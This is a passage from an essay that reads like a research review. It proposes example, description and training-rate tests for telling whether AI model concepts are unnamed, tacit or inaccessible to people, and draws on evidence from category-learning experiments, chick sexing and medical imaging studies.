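# Empirical tests for telling unnamed, tacit and inaccessible model concepts apart

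## Three kinds of concept and three tests

A neural network learns from its training data which properties of its inputs are useful to track. Some of these properties are things people already talk about, like the sentiment of a sentence. Others have no name, perhaps because nobody has needed one, because people can learn to spot the property but can't say how they do it, or because people can't learn it at all. Someone trying to understand or check an AI model would respond differently in each case, and experiments on human learning can help show which case holds.

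In an example from cancer pathology, Wulczyn and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, trained a network to predict survival from microscope slides of tumours that no pathologist had annotated. Tumour stage, grade and similar known variables explained only about 18% of the variance in the network's risk scores. To find out what else the network had learned, the team used a second network, which groups images by visual similarity, to sort small patches of the slides into clusters. One cluster that stood out showed aggressive-looking tumour cells right next to fat. Pathologists had no standard term for this, so the team named it the "tumor-adipose feature", as its members recount in *learning from deep learning*.

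(Strictly, the cluster belongs to the second network. The evidence that the survival network responds to the same thing is that patches in the cluster go with high risk scores, which is good evidence but indirect.)

The lack of a name was a small problem here, though some cases are harder. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* describes the feature in one line as the proximity of tumour cells to fat tissue. In the same year that Wulczyn and colleagues published, other researchers reported a very similar pattern that people can see under an ordinary microscope, according to *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers*.

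### Model concepts and what it takes to understand one

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, make the question testable by defining a *model concept* as a property whose value for any input x is c = f(x), where f is some function of the model. (Their version also lets f depend on the model's output.) The definition covers nearly everything, including "the model refuses to answer this question" and "neuron 1383 fires". Researchers often start from a *feature*, a unit or direction in the network's activations that they treat as a candidate concept. In the tumour case, x is a patch of a slide and c indicates whether the patch falls in the cluster.

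On this view, a person understands the concept to the extent that she can predict it. She looks at a new input x and guesses ĉ, and the experimenter compares ĉ with c. The inputs must be *held-out cases*, ones she did not see during training, because otherwise she could guess correctly from memory without understanding the concept. She doesn't have to explain her guesses, so the measure also works for knowledge that people can't put into words.

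When nobody can compute f for a new input, Kim and colleagues test performance on an end task instead, such as by checking whether a chess player's Elo rating rises after the lessons. This is a weaker measure because ratings rise for many reasons.

### What machines represent and people do not

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) taught chess grandmasters strategies taken from a game-playing program. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, they write M for what machines know and H for what humans know. The interesting region is *M−H*, what machines know and humans don't. The usual example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised both Lee and the commentators.

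Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should deal with M−H by coining words. Their premise is that humans and machines divide the world into different concepts, which makes interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models) a communication problem. A full trace of a network's arithmetic is too detailed to communicate anything, while a remark like "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage" is too vague to help much in controlling or trusting a model. The words that survive in a language have a level of detail between these two, and they can be combined to make new ones, as "house" is in "houseboat". A new word also guards against the wishful assumption that a model's concept matches a human one. When researchers found a single unit that tracked the sentiment of texts, they called it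 a sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would rather call its concept *sentiment* with a subscript M, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has identified.

Hewitt and colleagues mostly concede the objection that existing vocabulary will do if one uses enough of it. They say a description may be possible for any concept, but it might be long and cumbersome. Their complaint is therefore about convenience, which seems right for a concept like the tumour cluster. But a paragraph that a newcomer can read and then apply is very different from a book that nobody can hold in mind while looking at a slide, even though both are descriptions. Hewitt and colleagues also separate two problems, that people can't yet refer to new concepts concisely and that people don't yet understand them, and they offer new words as a solution only to the first.

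M−H contains concepts that people lack today for quite different reasons, and it doesn't show whether people could acquire a given concept by learning a word for it, through practice, or not at all. The tumour cluster was in M−H until someone described it. The chess strategies were in M−H too, and Schut and colleagues found them hard to label without oversimplifying, yet taught them through example positions. M−H also includes adversarial examples, inputs where a tiny and seemingly meaningless change flips a model's response, which Hewitt and colleagues expect people will never be able to reason over.

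### Unnamed, tacit and inaccessible

Three definitions separate the reasons:

- An *unnamed concept* is one that people can grasp and describe briefly once someone points it out, but for which no word exists.
- A *tacit concept* is one that people can learn to apply reliably but can't describe well enough for someone else to apply it.
- An *inaccessible concept* is one that people can't learn to apply above chance with any feasible training.

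Ordinary languages lack names for many concepts. Hewitt and colleagues mention the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a sense of warmth and coziness that sometimes includes friendship. English has no single word for it, but an English speaker who reads that description already has most of the idea.

"Tacit" is Michael Polanyi's word. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) gives the example of cyclists, who keep their balance without being able to say how. He also notes that people can recognize a friend's face at a glance, though any description of it would fit millions of strangers. He argues that people can teach things they cannot tell. A teacher who runs out of definitions has to point at instances, and the pupil has to work out what they have in common. A pupil who succeeds has learned something the teacher could not tell him. Polanyi says that medical students learn diagnosis at the bedside in this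 way, and that taxonomists learn to classify insects in the same way.

Polanyi's notion isn't precisely defined, though. The essay *tacit knowledge* (2020) remarks that he found it hard to say exactly what he meant, and that his slogan suggests a purely negative definition, on which the tacit is whatever people can't tell. But what people can't tell changes. Polanyi describes experiments in which certain nonsense syllables came before an electric shock. Subjects began to anticipate the shock but named the wrong syllables when asked. Once someone identifies the right syllables, anybody can watch out for them, and the knowledge stops being tacit. In another experiment, people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight to feel, and it's much less clear what they could ever report.

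The status of the best-known candidate for an inaccessible concept is also less certain than it seems. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, a task radiologists widely believe is almost impossible for people. The networks reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The team searched extensively for the cue, but body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave about 0.65. The networks could still predict race from images filtered until no anatomy was visible. Whatever they detect in the image has no name, although the race they predict from it does.

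But the experiments were on networks, and nobody tried to train radiologists, so the belief that people can't identify race from medical images is untested. In heart MRI, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that race classifiers respond most strongly to regions outside the heart, such as fat under the skin and image artefacts. A person could look for features like these, so part of this "inaccessible" cue may simply not have been described yet.

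The three-way division is a working classification, not an agreed standard. How a concept is classified depends on the learner. Schut and colleagues chose world-class grandmasters because new chess ideas were more likely to be within their reach. Some concepts also don't fit the division neatly. Anyone who hears the rule "the number of black squares in this grid is odd" can apply it by counting, but many people would never guess it from examples. The rule is an unnamed concept by the definitions above, though it fits somewhat awkwardly.

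### The three tests

*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that one person can usually pass a concept to another with a few examples or a short description. Two of the tests check whether this also works when the concept comes from a model.

In the *example test*, people study cases that carry the model's labels and then judge held-out cases. A pass means that they score reliably above chance. A fail is harder to read, because it depends on how much training they had. According to *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026), participants in experiments on learning invented words usually see only tens of examples and then face a similarly small number of test items. With 40 two-choice items, any score between roughly 35% and 65% is compatible with guessing. Forty examples are also nowhere near "any feasible training", when a taxonomist may need years. (The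 same paper uses neural networks as a sort of thermometer for how easy a concept is to learn. That can't settle the matter here, where the network already has the concept and the open question is about people.)

In the *description test*, a reader gets a short description of the concept, without examples, and judges or produces new cases, which the experimenter compares with the model's concept. Failure might mean that no adequate description exists, or only that this writer didn't find one. The reader can be a person or a language model. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) reports words that reliably steer a model's behaviour even though they seem to people to be unrelated to it. If a model passes the test, that is therefore only weak evidence that a person would.

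The *training-rate test* tracks how fast, and in what pattern, people improve over repeated trials with feedback. The idea is that someone who can put a rule into words only needs to find the right words, which might take a handful of trials. A skill like the taxonomist's develops gradually.

If the division is right, the results should look like this:

| Kind of concept | Example test | Description test | Training-rate test |
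|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed | Pass | Pass | Fast improvement |
| Tacit | Pass | Fail | Slow improvement |
| Inaccessible | Fail | Fail | No improvement; accuracy stays at chance |

Only the description test and the training rate separate unnamed concepts from tacit ones. If the description is clumsy, an unnamed concept will look tacit, and only the training rate can then reveal the mistake. Similarly, a tacit concept will look inaccessible if the experiment stops too early.

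### How much of the concept people recover

"Above chance" covers everything from 51% to 100%, so it helps to have a number for how far people get. The *recovered share* is

recovered share = (human accuracy − chance) / (model accuracy − chance)

Suppose a task has two answers, so chance is 50%. The model gets 90% right and trained people get 70%. The recovered share is (70 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.5, which means people reach half of the model's above-chance accuracy. With four equally likely answers and the same scores, chance would be 25% and the share would be 45/65, or about 0.69. A share above 1 means people beat the model.

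However, an experimenter can measure people's accuracy against either the model's concept, c, or the task's true label, such as whether the patient died of the cancer. The concept and the label differ whenever the model makes mistakes.

Suppose a model gets the true label right in 80% of two-choice cases. Ann has learned its concept perfectly, errors included, so she also gets 80% of the labels right and always agrees with the model. Ben has never seen the model, but he is right 80% of the time from his own expertise, and his errors are unrelated to the model's. He and the model agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so they agree in 68% of cases. Scored on true labels, Ann and Ben both have a recovered share of 1. Scored on agreement, where the model gets 100% by construction, Ann still has 1 and Ben has (68 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.36. Accuracy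 on the true label therefore can't show that someone has learned the model's concept. Agreement is a better measure, but Ben scores 0.36 without learning anything from the model, so a study that uses it needs to subtract a score measured before training.

Published studies differ in whether they measure agreement with the model or accuracy against a true label. Schut and colleagues measured agreement by counting how often grandmasters found the moves AlphaZero would choose. Gichoya and colleagues used a true label, scoring their networks against what patients reported about themselves. With the tumour slides one could measure both, but they test different things. A pathologist might learn to sort patches exactly as the clustering does without knowing why tumour cells near fat are associated with worse survival, and Wulczyn and colleagues left the biological explanation open.

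## Category-learning experiments in which the rule is known

Nobody knows in advance whether a concept taken from an AI model has a short description, so nobody can check whether the three tests classify it correctly. Psychologists who invent categories for their experiments know the rule because they write it. They then teach the category by trial and error and observe how people learn it. If the training-rate test works, people should learn a category quickly when its rule is statable, meaning that it can be written in a sentence or so and applied by someone else, and slowly when it isn't.

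### Six ways to sort eight objects

In the classic study, by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961), learners sorted eight objects that differed in three two-valued features, such as colour (black or white), size (large or small) and shape (square or triangle). Four objects belonged in category A and four in category B. There are 70 ways to divide eight objects this way, but *A boundedly rational model for category learning* explains that only six are structurally different, since it doesn't matter whether the deciding feature is colour or size.

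| Type | What decides the category | Example of category A |
|---|---|---|
| I | One feature | Everything black |
| II | Two features, in an either-or combination | Black squares and white triangles |
| III, IV, V | All three features; one strategy covers all but one member of each category | For Type IV: anything with at least two of the properties black, large and square |
| VI | All three features, with no shortcut | Anything with an odd number of the properties black, large and square |

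Type I is the easiest, followed by Type II, then Types III to V, which are about equally hard, and then Type VI. According to *Bidirectional Influences of Information Sampling and Concept Learning*, this order closely follows the number of features a learner has to consider. If people ignored the features and memorized the eight answers, all six types would be equally hard. *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* notes that researchers often conclude from the differences that people look for a rule.

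Shepard and his co-authors also noticed that the types people learned easily were the ones for which they could state simple rules. That is encouraging for the training-rate test, but Type VI is a problem for it. People learn Type VI more slowly than any other type, and psychologists usually describe it as a category that people must essentially memorize. Yet its rule fits in one line of the table, so it would pass a description test, like the odd-number rule for grids in the previous section. Learning speed in these experiments depends on how hard a rule is to find, and even a rule that is easy to state can be very hard to find.

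### Rule-based and information-integration categories

All six types have rules that can be stated. Ashby, Maddox and colleagues used features that vary continuously to create categories without such a rule. In a *rule-based* category, a simple rule about one or more features decides membership. In an *information-integration* category, the learner has to combine two or more features in a way that is hard to put into words.

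Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, used rectangles filled with green dots. Each rectangle has a size x and a dot density y, both on a scale from 0 to 100. In the rule-based task, a rectangle belongs to B if x is above 50. In the information-integration task, it belongs to B if x is greater than y. Four rectangles show the difference:

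| Size x | Density y | Rule-based task (x > 50?) | Information-integration task (x > y?) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | B | B |
| 70 | 85 | B | A |
| 30 | 10 | A | B |
| 30 | 60 | A | A |

On a plot of size against density, the boundary between A and B is a vertical line in the rule-based task and a diagonal in the other task. *Categorization* points out that the two tasks are the same apart from a 45-degree rotation. Consistent with this, the centres of A and B are 28.3 units apart in both tasks, and the rectangles scatter around them by the same amount.

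The rule "x is greater than y" is short, but a person sees a rectangle rather than two numbers, and size and density have no common unit. Telling someone "It belongs to B if it's larger than it is dense" therefore gives them very little to go on. Ashby, Smith and Rosedahl (2019), in *Dissociations between rule-based and information-integration categorization are not caused by differences*, call the best strategy in such tasks impossible to describe verbally. But this is a judgement about the shape of the boundary, which is weaker evidence than giving somebody a written description and watching them fail to use it.

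A learner can also do fairly well on the diagonal category with the wrong concept. Suppose she ignores density and calls every large rectangle B. Based on the means and variances that Edmunds and colleagues list, she would be right about 77% of the time. The correct rule is almost always right, so her recovered share is about 0.54. She passes the example test comfortably and can describe her rule, but she has learned a different category that overlaps with the right one.

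### Delayed feedback and the two-system dispute

Ashby, Maddox and colleagues explain the contrast between the two tasks with a theory called COVIS ("competition between verbal and implicit systems"). In this theory, people have a verbal system that uses working memory to invent and test simple rules, and a procedural system that gradually links regions of the stimulus space to responses. People rely on the verbal system at first and shift to the procedural one if their rules keep failing.

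If COVIS is right, delaying feedback might be a better test for tacit concepts than measuring the speed of learning. The procedural system needs a dopamine signal to arrive while the brain cells involved in the response are still active, which they are for only a few seconds. Late feedback should therefore ruin information-integration learning but not affect rule learning. Maddox, Ashby and Bohil (2003) found roughly this pattern with delays of 2.5, 5 or 10 seconds.

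Smith, Boomer and colleagues (2013), in *Deferred Feedback Sharply Dissociates Implicit and Explicit Category Learning*, used a harsher version in which people judged six rectangles in a row before getting any feedback. In the replication by Edmunds and colleagues, people heard a high tone for each correct answer and then a low tone for each error, so they learned how many answers they had got right but not which ones. Someone testing a rule such as "large means B" can still learn a lot from six high tones, but someone with no rule in mind can't tell which response to strengthen. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, deferring feedback impaired information-integration learning but did not affect learning of a one-feature rule.

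Critics think one learning system can produce all these results. Information-integration tasks are usually harder, and a disruption may lower performance more on a harder task. Dunn, Newell and Kalish (2012), in *The Effect of Feedback Delay and Feedback Type on Perceptual Category Learning*, start from the statistical point that the same loss of learning can lower scores by different amounts on different tasks. If a disturbance set every learner back equally, but this lowered scores by two percentage points on the easy task and ten on the hard one, the disturbance would look selective even though only the amount learned had changed.

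Their remedy is *state-trace analysis*, which plots each experimental condition as a point on a graph, with accuracy on the rule-based task on one axis and accuracy on the information-integration task on the other. If a single underlying quantity determines both, all the points lie on one rising curve. Points off the curve are evidence for a second quantity. Dunn and colleagues used this method to reanalyse data on a well-known finding, that swapping the response keys after training reduces accuracy more on information-integration categories. They couldn't reject a single curve (p = .23), so the finding no longer supports the claim that the procedural system stores particular responses.

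They then re-ran the delay experiment with 130 students, four categories (so chance was 25%) and a gap of half a second or five seconds before feedback. During the gap, people saw a striped patch much like the ones they were sorting. The delay selectively hurt information-integration learning, and this time the analysis rejected a single curve (p = .039). That result depends on leaving out people who were still near chance at the end, including 16 of the 32 in the delayed information-integration group. With everyone included, p was .183.

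Next, Dunn and colleagues replaced the striped patch with a fixed cross-hatch pattern and kept the five-second delay. The selective effect disappeared. This is hard to reconcile with COVIS, under which the effect should depend on the length of the delay and not on the picture shown during it. A simpler explanation is that the striped patches interfered with people's memory of the similar patches they had just judged.

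In *Deferred Feedback Does not Dissociate Implicit and Explicit Category-Learning Systems*, Le Pelley, Newell and Nosofsky (2019) objected that the rule-based task in Smith and colleagues' experiment had one relevant feature, while the information-integration task had two. They therefore added a rule-based task with two relevant features, in which short, upright lines are A and all other lines are B. This rule is easy to state, but deferred feedback impaired learning just as much as it did in the information-integration task.

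Ashby and colleagues defended the two-system account in a reply the same year. They derived two predictions that distinguish it from the difficulty account, checked them against a wide range of published data, and concluded that the evidence was overwhelmingly against the difficulty account. Smith's group had reported another dissociation in *One-back reinforcement dissociates implicit-procedural and explicit-declarative category learning*, using feedback that arrives one trial late.

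Edmunds and colleagues then noticed that Smith's group had used dot-filled rectangles and Le Pelley's group had used lines. They repeated both experiments and added the missing combination, a two-feature rule with dots. Each participant did 600 trials. The scores below are averages for the last 100 trials and exclude participants who scored under 60%.

| Stimuli | Category | Immediate feedback | Deferred feedback |
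|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | One-feature rule | 85% | 84% |
| Dots | Information-integration | 82% | 71% |
| Lines | Two-feature rule | 82% | 74% |
| Dots | Two-feature rule | 76% | 72% |
| Dots | Information-integration | 84% | 70% |
| Dots (repeat) | Two-feature rule | 75% | 72% |
| Dots (repeat) | Information-integration | 82% | 70% |

Both earlier results were replicated. With lines, a direct comparison found that deferred feedback impaired learning of the two-feature rule and the information-integration category about equally. With dots, it impaired learning of the information-integration category clearly more, even when the rule also involved two features. Edmunds and colleagues conclude that neither COVIS nor the difficulty account can easily explain the whole pattern. COVIS includes nothing that distinguishes dots from lines, and the difficulty account has to explain why deferred feedback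 did more harm to the information-integration category, which people learned at least as well as the rule when feedback was immediate.

The immediate-feedback column matters most for the training-rate test. With dots, people averaged 75% or 76% on the two-feature rule and 82% to 84% on the category that supposedly has no verbal rule. Labelling the two categories by accuracy after 500 trials would therefore have swapped them. With lines and deferred feedback, 17 people failed to reach 60% on a rule that fits in one short sentence.

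Le Pelley and colleagues had worried that the dots might have an "emergent dimension", some further property that people notice directly. The stimulus formulas that Edmunds and colleagues published suggest a candidate. In the last two experiments in the table, the information-integration boundary separates rectangles that are small or sparse from ones that are large or dense. The total number of dots is area times density, and for typical members it works out at 900 to 1,000 in category A and 1,800 to 2,100 in category B. "More dots means B" would sort about 94% of the rectangles correctly, where the diagonal boundary itself allows about 95%. So this category may have had a four-word description all along. (The trick doesn't work in the first experiment, whose boundary runs along the other diagonal and where typical members of both categories have roughly 1,300 to 1,400 dots.)

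The data don't show whether anybody sorted the rectangles by dot count. If people did, it is even more puzzling that late feedback hurt their performance. Either way, an experimenter can write the rule for a category and still overlook a shorter description of it. The same could easily happen with a direction in a network's activations.

Other recent work also casts doubt on a clean split between the tasks. In *The Effect of Concurrent Auditory Working Memory Task in Auditory Category Learning* (2025), people learned categories of sounds while also doing a memory task. COVIS predicts that the memory task should mainly hurt rule learning, but it hurt both kinds of category learning. Most people seemed to be using rules in both category-learning tasks, which would explain the result, though Edmunds and colleagues warn that the usual methods for inferring strategies from responses often misclassify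 them. Crossley and colleagues found that delaying feedback impaired learning even in a one-feature task where they had told people which feature mattered. These people still had to learn the cut-off, which is often missing from the verbal version of a rule, as in "Large ones are B", which doesn't specify how large.

The number of learning systems is still in dispute, and delaying feedback isn't a reliable way to identify tacit concepts. Whether the delay has an effect depends on the picture shown during it and on whether the experiment uses dots or lines.

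### Sudden and gradual improvement

The shape of the learning curve might distinguish rule discovery from skill learning better than the average score does. Someone who discovers a rule should go from guessing to near-perfect accuracy almost at once, while someone learning a skill should improve gradually.

Published learning curves usually can't show whether individuals learned suddenly or gradually, because they average over people. Suppose three learners each jump from 50% to 100% correct, one after ten blocks of trials, one after twenty and one after thirty. Their average rises from 50% to 67% to 83% to 100%, which looks like gradual learning even though each person improved all at once. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, simulated 50 such learners and got a smooth average curve that didn't match any individual's.

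Smith and Ell recommend *backward learning curves*, which align people's results by when each person succeeds. The analyst finds the block in which each person first reaches a criterion and then stays there, labels it block 0, and averages people's scores in the blocks before and after it. They applied this to two earlier experiments with one-feature rules, using blocks of six trials and a criterion of five out of six correct (83%). In one experiment, people sorted striped patches and averaged 56% before the criterion and 97% after it. In the other, which used dot-filled rectangles, they went from 55% to 96%. Nearly all of the gain came between one block and the next.

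This method could create an artificial jump. The block just before the criterion can't contain a high score, because the criterion run would then have started earlier, and the blocks after it can't contain low ones. To measure the distortion, Smith and Ell simulated 676 kinds of learner with known true accuracy before and after the criterion. Simulated learners who scored 55% before the criterion had a true accuracy of about 56%, and those who scored 96% after it had a true accuracy close to 96%. The jump in the human data is therefore real.

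The jump was also too sharp for the leading theories to reproduce. Smith and Ell tried 8,960 parameter settings of ALCOVE, a model that classifies new cases by their similarity to remembered ones, and 23,040 settings of the rule-learning part of COVIS. Neither produced a comparable jump in true accuracy, because both adjust in small steps. So COVIS doesn't reproduce how people discover verbal rules, even though it has a special system for them.

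This evidence has a large gap when it comes to sorting concepts. Smith and Ell analysed only rule-based tasks. They rely on the wider literature for the claim that people improve gradually on information-integration categories, and didn't plot the backward curves that would show it. There is some reason to expect jumps there too. A learner who discovers "large means B" on the diagonal category would jump from 50% to about 77% correct and stay there. Her curve would be sudden, but its plateau at about 77% would indicate that she was using this simple rule.

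People can also learn a statable category gradually. *Comparing methods of category learning* fitted an S-shaped curve to each person who learned a Type II category, the one with black squares and white triangles. Most of them improved very abruptly, but about 10% improved slowly, as one would expect if they were memorizing the objects one at a time. The category was the same for everyone, so the shape of a curve partly reflects how a person approached the task.

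Sudden learning makes it hard to tell whether a concept is inaccessible. Before the jump, the people in Smith and Ell's data scored 55% or 56%, barely better than guessing, and nothing in their scores indicated that they were about to succeed. Gradual learning at least shows some progress. If an experimenter stops after 200 trials with scores still flat at chance, the concept could be one that people cannot learn, or it could have a one-sentence rule that they would have found at trial 250.

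### When the features have no names

The experiments so far used features that everybody can name, such as size and colour. Features in a neural network are often harder to name. In *Finding categories through words*, Zettersten and Lupyan (2020) studied how the lack of a name affects category learning.

They needed colours that people do and don't agree on how to name, and took them from an online survey in which about 135,000 people had named colours nearly three million times. To measure agreement they used Simpson's diversity index, which is the chance that two answers drawn at random are the same:

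D = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here N is the number of answers and nᵢ is the number of people who gave the i-th name. If six people say "red" and four say "pink", D is (30 + 12) / 90, or 0.47. If the other four each give a different name, D falls to 30/90, or 0.33. The easy colours in the first experiments, such as blue and orange, had values from 0.65 to 0.73. The hard ones had values from 0.05 to 0.13, and people gave one of them names like "light dusty rose".

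In the first experiment, 50 people sorted circles made up of three coloured slices. One slice decided the category, so the rule always had the form "circles with this colour are A". The two groups differed only in the colours they saw. Over 24 training trials, the group with nameable colours got 84.0% right and the other group got 67.7%. The recovered shares were 0.68 and 0.35, measured on training trials rather than held-out cases. The group with nameable colours also improved faster.

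In Zettersten and Lupyan's first experiment, the two nameable colours that decided the category differed more from each other than the two hard-to-name ones did, which could have explained their advantage. The second experiment used a nameable pair that differed less, red and brown, and people with nameable colours still did better, at 82.7% correct against 75.0%. Across both experiments, 18 of the 100 people scored below 75% on the last block, and 16 of those 18 had the hard-to-name colours.

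Five more experiments varied the colours and then used shapes. The advantage appeared every time, with effect sizes between 0.46 and 1.12 standard deviations. The smallest effect came from the experiment with perhaps the tightest control, in which the easy-to-name and hard-to-name shapes were the same tangram figures (silhouettes made from a few flat pieces), rotated so that the easy ones looked like something. This suggests that the larger effects partly reflect something besides names, such as how vivid the colours were, though 0.46 is still a sizeable effect for a change in rotation.

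Two further studies found the same advantage. *Namable spatial features improve category learning* (Zherdeva and Kotov, 2018) tested 59 adults and found it for the location of images. *Nameability Supports Rule-Based Category Learning* (2023), a follow-up by Zettersten and colleagues, found an effect of 1.06 standard deviations in 90 adults and 0.57 by the last block in 97 children aged four to six. Children who knew more of the difficult colour words did better on the categories made from difficult colours. This fits the idea that the words help, but these children may also have paid more attention to colours in the first place.

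Zettersten and Lupyan think that words supply the hypotheses people try. "It's about redness" comes to mind more easily than "it's about that pinkish-purplish colour". They also show how a word can change the kind of category being learned. For example, shapes made of one horizontal and one vertical line might be sorted by how far the vertical line is shifted both sideways and up or down. In principle the learner has to integrate two features, but anyone who can read will see that one group looks like a T and the other like an L.

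This complicates the prediction that people learn unnamed concepts fast. In the tumour example from the previous section, the concept had no name, but its parts, "tumour cells" and "fat", did, so a pathologist could have tried combining them. If the parts have no names either, people should learn more slowly, even when the rule is very simple. An experimenter who saw only the 67.7% might well have classified the category as tacit.

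### How much a curve can reveal

Learning speed is a poor guide to whether a person is using a rule they can state. In *Comparing methods of category learning*, people who said they had used the best rule learned faster than people who said they had memorized the objects, by 0.39 standard deviations. These self-reports may not be reliable. If speeds follow a bell curve in both groups, a random rule-user learns faster than a random memorizer about 61% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The same calculation gives 76% for the first colour experiment, where the effect was 1.01. The tasks and measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but slow learning seems to be at least as good a sign of missing names as of a missing rule.

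A sudden jump in accuracy, particularly to nearly 100%, is stronger evidence of a rule, because it's hard to see how someone could do that without having found one. How much stronger depends on how often people also jump when a category has no statable rule, which the experiments above didn't measure. About 90% of successful learners jumped on the statable Type II category. If only 5% of people jump when there is no statable rule, a jump favours a statable rule by 18 to 1. If half of them do, perhaps because they find shortcuts like "large means B", it favours one by less than 2 to 1. Someone could estimate this percentage by drawing backward curves for information-integration tasks that already have trial-by-trial data.

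Experimenters can also test a real model concept more directly. When a learner's accuracy jumps, they can ask her to write down what she noticed, then give the note to someone who hasn't seen the examples. If that person can sort new cases as well as the learner, the concept has a short description, even if it took a long time to find.

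## Perceptual skills that experts could not explain

Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, gave beginners a note of this kind for a skill that experts can't explain. Egg producers want to remove male chicks as early as possible because males eat feed and never lay, but the sexes look almost identical at a day old. Professional sexers open the chick's cloaca (the vent under its tail), look for about half a second, and sort around 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy.

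*The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that expert chick sexers often say they have no idea how they decide. One told a colleague, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel". Philosophers discuss chick sexing as an apparent case of knowledge without justification, and it also looks like a clear example of a tacit concept.

### A one-page guide to sexing chicks

Biederman first came across the problem of sexing chicks in a psychology textbook, which reprinted 18 pictures of chick genitals from a 1941 poultry journal. He studied them on and off for almost twenty years without finding a difference between males and females. Nearly all the colleagues he asked had failed too.

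He and Shiffrar then read a newspaper article about Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. They watched him work and asked him to circle the part of each picture that mattered. He circled the bead, a bump about the size of a pinhead. Once they knew where to look, the psychologists could see that the bead bulges outwards in males and is flat or concave in females. They sketched the two shapes for Carlson, who agreed that these distinguished the sexes.

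So the expert could point to the right place, and other people worked out how to describe it. Some sexers already called males "round" and females "pointy", but none of the five professionals whom Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed remembered seeing a simple diagram during training. They had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked the results. They estimated that they needed an average of 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy, and two to six years to reach their best. Horsey, however, describes the training as more explicit, with teachers pointing out the cues.

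Biederman and Shiffrar's instructions fit on one page and took about a minute to read. Readers had to find two large cylindrical lobes near the bottom of the picture and look between the ends of the lobes or slightly above them. Male genitals would look round and full, "like a ball or watermelon", while female genitals would look either flattish or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. Two sketches illustrated each sex.

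In the experiment, 36 students and academics with no experience of chicks sorted the 18 pictures, knowing that half were male. About half of them then read the instructions, and all 36 sorted the pictures again in a new order. Nobody told them which answers were right. The five professionals sorted the pictures once.

| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the instructions in between | 60.5% | 84% |
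| Novices who didn't | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professional sexers | 72% | |

People with a minute's instruction scored 84%, while professionals with an average of 24 years' experience scored 72%. If the professionals take the place of the model, the recovered share is (84 − 50) / (72 − 50), or about 1.5.

The picture test understates the professionals' skill, partly because the journal had chosen the pictures to show rare and difficult types. Weighting each picture by how often its type occurs raises the professionals' score to 84.1% and the instructed novices' to 89.8%, and lowers the recovered share to about 1.2. A sexer holding a live chick can also squeeze the bead and watch its shape change. One picture shows a female's bead from an angle that makes it look convex, and all five professionals got it wrong.

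The pattern of errors is more informative than the averages. Before the instructions, the novices' accuracy on each picture correlated only 0.21 with the professionals'. Afterwards the correlation was 0.82, higher than the 0.57 that Biederman and Shiffrar found between randomly split groups of professionals. The novices now tended to fail on the same pictures as the professionals, which suggests that they had learned much of the professionals' concept rather than just another cue that works.

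Biederman and Shiffrar tested their rule on the same 18 pictures they had used to find it, with no held-out cases. This is a serious weakness, because a rule can fit so few pictures partly by luck. I doubt luck explains much of the result, though, because Carlson, who had seen millions of other chicks, endorsed the rule.

The page also contained sketches, and nobody tested the words alone, so it isn't quite a description test. The rule also probably doesn't cover the whole skill. The professionals talked about learning "types" of chick, with estimates ranging from 45 types of each sex to over 1,000. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that sexers match a chick to a remembered type when its bead has no clear shape. Such chicks are rare, but they matter to a hatchery that demands 99% accuracy, so the skill behind the last few percentage points could still be tacit.

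Horsey argues that experts in general rely on particular features, even when they feel that they are recognizing the whole thing at once. His main evidence comes from reading. People feel that they take in whole words at a glance, but when asked whether a word on a screen names a flower, they often accept "rows", which sounds like "rose". They must be converting letters into sounds without noticing.

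Birdwatchers similarly identify birds from a distance by their "jizz", or overall look. In one of Horsey's anecdotes, a crowd gathered to see a wader whose jizz nobody recognized. When it landed nearby, they saw that it belonged to a very common species but had lost its tail. The tail had evidently been part of what they usually recognized, whether or not any of them would have listed it.

### Learning from labelled medical images

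Chick sexing is weak evidence for tacit concepts because the skill turned out to have a short description. Medical images might provide better evidence. Radiologists sometimes sense that a mammogram (a breast X-ray) is abnormal without being able to point to anything. They judge this better than chance after seeing the image for half a second, even when it shows the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one.

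In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023) tried to teach this ability to people with no medical training. Nineteen people started and 15 finished. In each of nine sessions, they judged 720 mammograms, and after each judgment they learned only whether the mammogram was normal or abnormal. Many of the abnormal images had no visible lesion, because they showed the breast opposite the one with cancer or were taken years before the cancer appeared. The participants also took a test of 200 other mammograms before training, after it, and 7 to 10 days later. They saw each test image for half a second and got no feedback.

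The team measured performance with d′, which separates the ability to tell two categories apart from a habit of favouring one answer:

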